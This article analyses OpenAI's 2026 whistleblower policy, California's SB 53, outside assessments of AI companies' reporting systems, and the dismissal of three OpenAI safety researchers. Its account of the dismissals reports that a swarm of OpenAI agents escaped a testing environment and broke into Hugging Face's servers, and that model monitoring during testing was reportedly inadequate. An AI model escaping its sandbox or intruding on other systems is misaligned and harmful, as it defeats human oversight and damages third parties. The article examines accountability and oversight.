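Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this definition could cover a large share of a company's staff or only part of its safety team. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from certain causes, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping human control.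 Other employees can still report violations of the Act under California's older whistleblower law.

The employee in the example would need to choose their words carefully, because failing to follow a published safety framework can violate the Act, and OpenAI has two frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under SB 53 and that the Preparedness Framework covers the company's own approach, which sometimes goes beyond the law. The two overlap. The Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, so a launch without adequate safeguards might breach both. But breaking a rule that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may not violate SB 53.

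SB 53 also requires a large developer to run an internal channel for anonymous reports and to send whoever makes a report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. The developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone the report accuses. It must tell covered employees about their rights, for instance through a permanent notice at work or a written notice every year.

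AIWI found that OpenAI's policy meets the core requirements by providing an anonymous channel, banning retaliation and allowing external reporting. It found no commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, or the notice of rights. The law requires OpenAI to do these things but not to describe them in this policy, so their absence from it does not show that the company is breaking the law. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may already do them.

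The lack of monthly updates is a bigger problem than AIWI suggests. AIWI credits OpenAI with an update after 30 days, but that update is part of the misconduct procedure. A report of catastrophic danger would normally go to the safety review, for which the policy provides no interim updates. Another problem is that SB 53 requires updates on an "investigation," while OpenAI maintains that its safety review is not a formal investigation.

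OpenAI's policy goes further than the law in other respects. It covers contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, and lets staff raise safety concerns about harm far below the law's threshold of 50 casualties. AIWI also praised OpenAI for letting all employees use the anonymous channel.

The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which would not deter OpenAI, but a lawsuit might. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. The court can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

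### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's assessment

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) evaluated the 2024 policy before OpenAI replaced it. It used the EU's whistleblower directive and best-practice principles from the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, and checked OpenAI's claims against Future of Life Institute data. Its outside experts included Wim Vandekerckhove, convenor of the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems, and Sonya Smallets, a San Francisco employment lawyer.

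On 27 January 2026, AIWI published a preliminary comparison of its earlier recommendations with the new policy. It judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of the thirteen recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. The three critical improvements were a central role for Compliance, a separate category for AI safety concerns, and deadlines for communicating with whistleblowers. AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company.

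The count overstates the improvement. AIWI itself describes the first two critical improvements as partial. Giving Compliance the main role helps because a company's lawyers must act in its interest. But Legal still receives reports and, according to OpenAI's announcement, helps handle potential violations. The deadlines do not apply to the safety review, as the worked example shows.

AIWI disclosed that it had shared its findings with OpenAI's leadership and discussed them with the company. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy, so it is unclear how much AIWI's criticism contributed to the changes. This contact could make a reviewer more lenient, though AIWI still found much to criticise.

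Its most serious criticism is that OpenAI's ban on retaliation may give employees no rights in court beyond those they already have by statute, and that the policy does not warn them of this. US technology companies usually employ people at will, meaning that the company can dismiss employees without giving a reason, and their contracts typically preserve that freedom whatever an internal policy promises. OpenAI also does not rule out using lawyer-client confidentiality to withhold records of its investigation from an employee who sues.

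AIWI also could not tell how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing function can investigate senior management on its own initiative and hire outside experts without approval. That is a good answer, but employees would have more reason to rely on it if these powers were in the policy.

Employees who disagree with an outcome have no stated right of appeal and no direct route to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy also does not provide for regular reports to the board, staff or public on how the system is performing. Without these reports, even the directors may not know whether people trust the Integrity Line enough to use it.

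AIWI promised a full evaluation against international standards and California law. It does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

### How other AI companies compare

Publishing its policy has exposed OpenAI to criticism that most of its competitors avoid by keeping theirs private. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which suggested that OpenAI's revision could put pressure on the others. In its July 2026 index, which uses evidence up to 3 June, the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblower policy. Anthropic's is much narrower. It covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and leaves other misconduct to unpublished policies, as AIWI noted.

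The index also scores the quality of each company's arrangements on 29 items, from 0 to 10. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0, and none of the other four scored above 0.5. Google could score well without publishing a policy because the institute counts survey answers. OpenAI had the best score for investigations, largely because of its deadlines. It trailed Anthropic, Google and Meta on AI-specific provisions, partly because its policy did not explicitly cover misleading communications to regulators or the public.

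The order of the top three means very little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although the 2026 policy provides for it. If the overall score is the average of the five category scores, which fits OpenAI's published figures, full marks on that item would raise OpenAI to about 5.6, almost level with Anthropic. But the institute also gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about executives, while AIWI found no separate process for them in the policy.

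A good policy also does not guarantee good conduct. Meta scored reasonably well while enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The index's reviewers also thought OpenAI's record was inconsistent with its policy. They noted that in January 2026 it dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, though OpenAI said the dismissal was for sexual discrimination.

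## The dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, less than nine months after it rewrote its whistleblower policy. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers deny this, and some members of Congress suspected that OpenAI was punishing whistleblowers.

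OpenAI was already under pressure over the behaviour of its models. In July, a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incident independently. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and he and Balesni worked on the company's own investigation (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

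### What each side says

In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of violating its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", as Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*. It added that its safety teams see internal information that requires deep trust, and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI has not publicly said what any of the three did, so most of the detail comes from the researchers, who each give a different reason for their dismissal.

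| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" | He removed sensitive details from material before sharing it |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not act on her request to remove it |

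Korbak says OpenAI gave him this reason orally, not in writing, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Wang says she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. Her account should be the easiest to check, since a request to an IT department normally leaves a record.

Wang's account involves no disclosure to outsiders. According to early news reports, all three researchers had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation. If Wang is right about why she lost her job, those reports were wrong about her. The word "accessing" in OpenAI's statement fits her account.

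On 8 October the three researchers published a four-page letter. They denied dealing with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs", and denied leaking concerns to The Information about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that they worried OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. They addressed the letter to several oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The 2026 policy gives employees no direct route to that committee.

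OpenAI replied on X the next day. It called the researchers' conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers feared that OpenAI might abandon a recent safety commitment, but the company denied that it had done so, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

### What is not public

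OpenAI has not described the information or named anyone who received it. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) instead describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. It adds that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, which may help explain why the company was nervous.

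OpenAI would have good reason to protect either kind of information from competitors and foreign governments. But someone investigating how agents escaped from a test might well need to know how the infrastructure was built.

The most specific report concerns Signal, an encrypted messaging app with an optional setting that deletes messages automatically. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found this setting turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

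Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of leaking. Someone passing on secrets would probably use them, but so do many people who just want privacy. They also make it harder for either side to show what was said. An employer can reasonably object to staff discussing work in a channel that leaves no record, but that is a different offence from leaking, and OpenAI has not said which it found.

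According to Constantin, the researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Korbak's job, because METR could hardly have investigated the Hugging Face incident without seeing confidential information. They probably mean that they shared nothing without permission, which is closer to the wording of their letter.

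OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said he lost his job after sharing a safety document with outside researchers.

### How the whistleblower policy applies

OpenAI's January 2026 policy protects reports inside the company and to public authorities, and treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. METR and Redwood are private organisations, so an employee who gave them confidential information without permission would have no protection under the policy, however serious the danger.

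If the researchers did what OpenAI alleges, the company could dismiss them for misconduct under its own rules, even if their intentions were good. They would have been much safer taking the same information to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI the same week as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and AI risks.

If the researchers' account is correct, Korbak and Balesni committed no misconduct by talking to outsiders, because OpenAI had asked them to. But the policy still gives them little protection. It forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns, and an employee who answers an evaluator's questions as part of the job is not clearly raising one.

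To use the policy, the three researchers would need to show that OpenAI dismissed them over a concern they had raised internally. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation." If so, the dismissals would violate at least the spirit of the policy, but he would still need to connect his dismissal to a particular report. OpenAI's staff probably work at will, so the company could probably dismiss him even for doing his job properly, unless he had made a legally protected report. If he had, California's SB 53 might require OpenAI to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway.

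Both sides could also be partly right. Korbak complains that OpenAI objected to the *way* he communicated with METR, so the company may have accepted that he should talk to METR but thought he had said too much. The outcome would then depend on what limits OpenAI had set and whether he knew them. If OpenAI had never made them clear, dismissing him without warning was harsh even if he overstepped.

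The policy matters less in Wang's case. If she opened one email by accident and reported it at once, dismissal looks far too harsh. It would look less so if she had read or copied more than she says, and OpenAI's phrase "pattern of misconduct" implies more than one accident. OpenAI has not said whether the phrase applies to each of the three researchers or only to the group.

### Should the law protect disclosures to private safety groups?

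Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, commented before the researchers had told their side. Nolan quotes him as having no firm opinion on the dismissals because he didn't know what the researchers had shared or with whom. Bullock said that California protects whistleblowers who disclose information to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but that he knew of no law protecting disclosure to a private safety organisation. He thought such disclosure "probably shouldn't be" protected, but added that this did not necessarily make the dismissals right.

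Bullock's post does not explain why such disclosures should go unprotected, but a 2025 article he wrote with Arnold suggests a reason. They warned that too broad a whistleblower law could let disgruntled employees give important technical secrets to competitors. A safety group is not a competitor, but a law that protected disclosure to any private organisation would have to distinguish between the two, which is harder than defining public authorities.

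*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), a commentary by Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch, treats the dismissals as evidence of a larger problem. On 12 September, Altman had said it was a great idea to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump described the commitments as "morally binding". News of the dismissals came two days later.

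Turner, Scorah and Koch argue that a company that voluntarily polices itself shares only what it wants to. They point out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident secret for weeks until outside investigators found it. In their view, a company that can dismiss the people who talk to its evaluators controls what those evaluators learn.

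Korbak and Balesni's argument is stronger on self-policing than on the dismissals. The record of late disclosure would be troubling even if OpenAI had dismissed nobody. But the claim that OpenAI punished people for sharing information with evaluators depends on what Korbak and Balesni say they were told. OpenAI has not linked the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. A company can also sincerely welcome auditors and still forbid its staff to send them confidential material informally.

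Bullock could accept most of this criticism without changing his mind about the law. The main disagreement is over whether public authorities are an adequate alternative. In early October 2026 they were at least paying attention, since the Federal Trade Commission had also opened an investigation into AI safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. But a regulator may lack the expertise to understand a technical warning quickly, which is a large part of why companies bring in groups like METR. The case for legal protection is therefore strongest for disclosures to an evaluator the company appointed, about the subject it was appointed to examine, and much weaker for private chats with a friend at a safety organisation.

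### The House letter of 29 October

Representative Greg Casar of Texas called the dismissals "outrageous" on X within days and said that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman with 11 sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November.

The lawmakers asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. Full answers would settle much of the dispute. The lawmakers wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

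The letter called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but they say that they did their jobs and leaked nothing, not that they revealed wrongdoing to outsiders. A promise to protect whistleblowers would not clearly cover them unless it also covered authorised work with evaluators.

Another passage in the letter may matter more for OpenAI's internal reporting. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Constantin's account of the letter does not identify the two employees, so it is unclear whether they are among the people OpenAI later dismissed.

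If the report is accurate, the employees did what OpenAI's policy encourages and executives heard them, but it made no difference. The safety review in the 2026 policy might not have helped either, since executives who know about a risk can pass the review and still go ahead.

OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer to the October letter by early December 2026. It had replied to an earlier letter, dated 10 August, from Rep. Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress. On 2 September, Casar's office (2026) published his response, in which he called the reply "insufficient" and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for. According to the October letter, the reply also had not mentioned the two employees' warnings. No lawsuit by the three researchers seems to have become public, though they could have complained to a regulator confidentially.

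### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change

Senator Grassley's bill would protect people who report AI dangers even where nobody has broken the law, but the danger must be "substantial and specific" and concern public safety, public health or national security. The bill also covers reports of security weaknesses that could let foreign countries or others steal a company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House.

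In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold thought the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, because it had support in both parties and little opposition from industry. It does not seem to have become law since then. Bullock mentioned no new federal protection when describing existing law in October 2026.

The bill would help most with internal warnings like the one about monitoring. An employee who tells an executive that the company isn't monitoring its models properly may not be describing anything illegal, and California's older whistleblower law covers only violations of law. But the employee would still have to show that the danger was specific enough. Bullock and Arnold expect the bill not to protect reports of highly speculative future harms. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could have argued that any harm from poor monitoring was highly speculative.

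The bill would probably not protect disclosures to private evaluators, because Bullock and Arnold say it does not cover disclosures to watchdog groups. It does cover internal reports, so Korbak might argue that METR was part of the company's internal process because OpenAI had brought it in to investigate. A court could easily disagree, and the argument would be even harder to make for private Signal messages to a researcher at Redwood.
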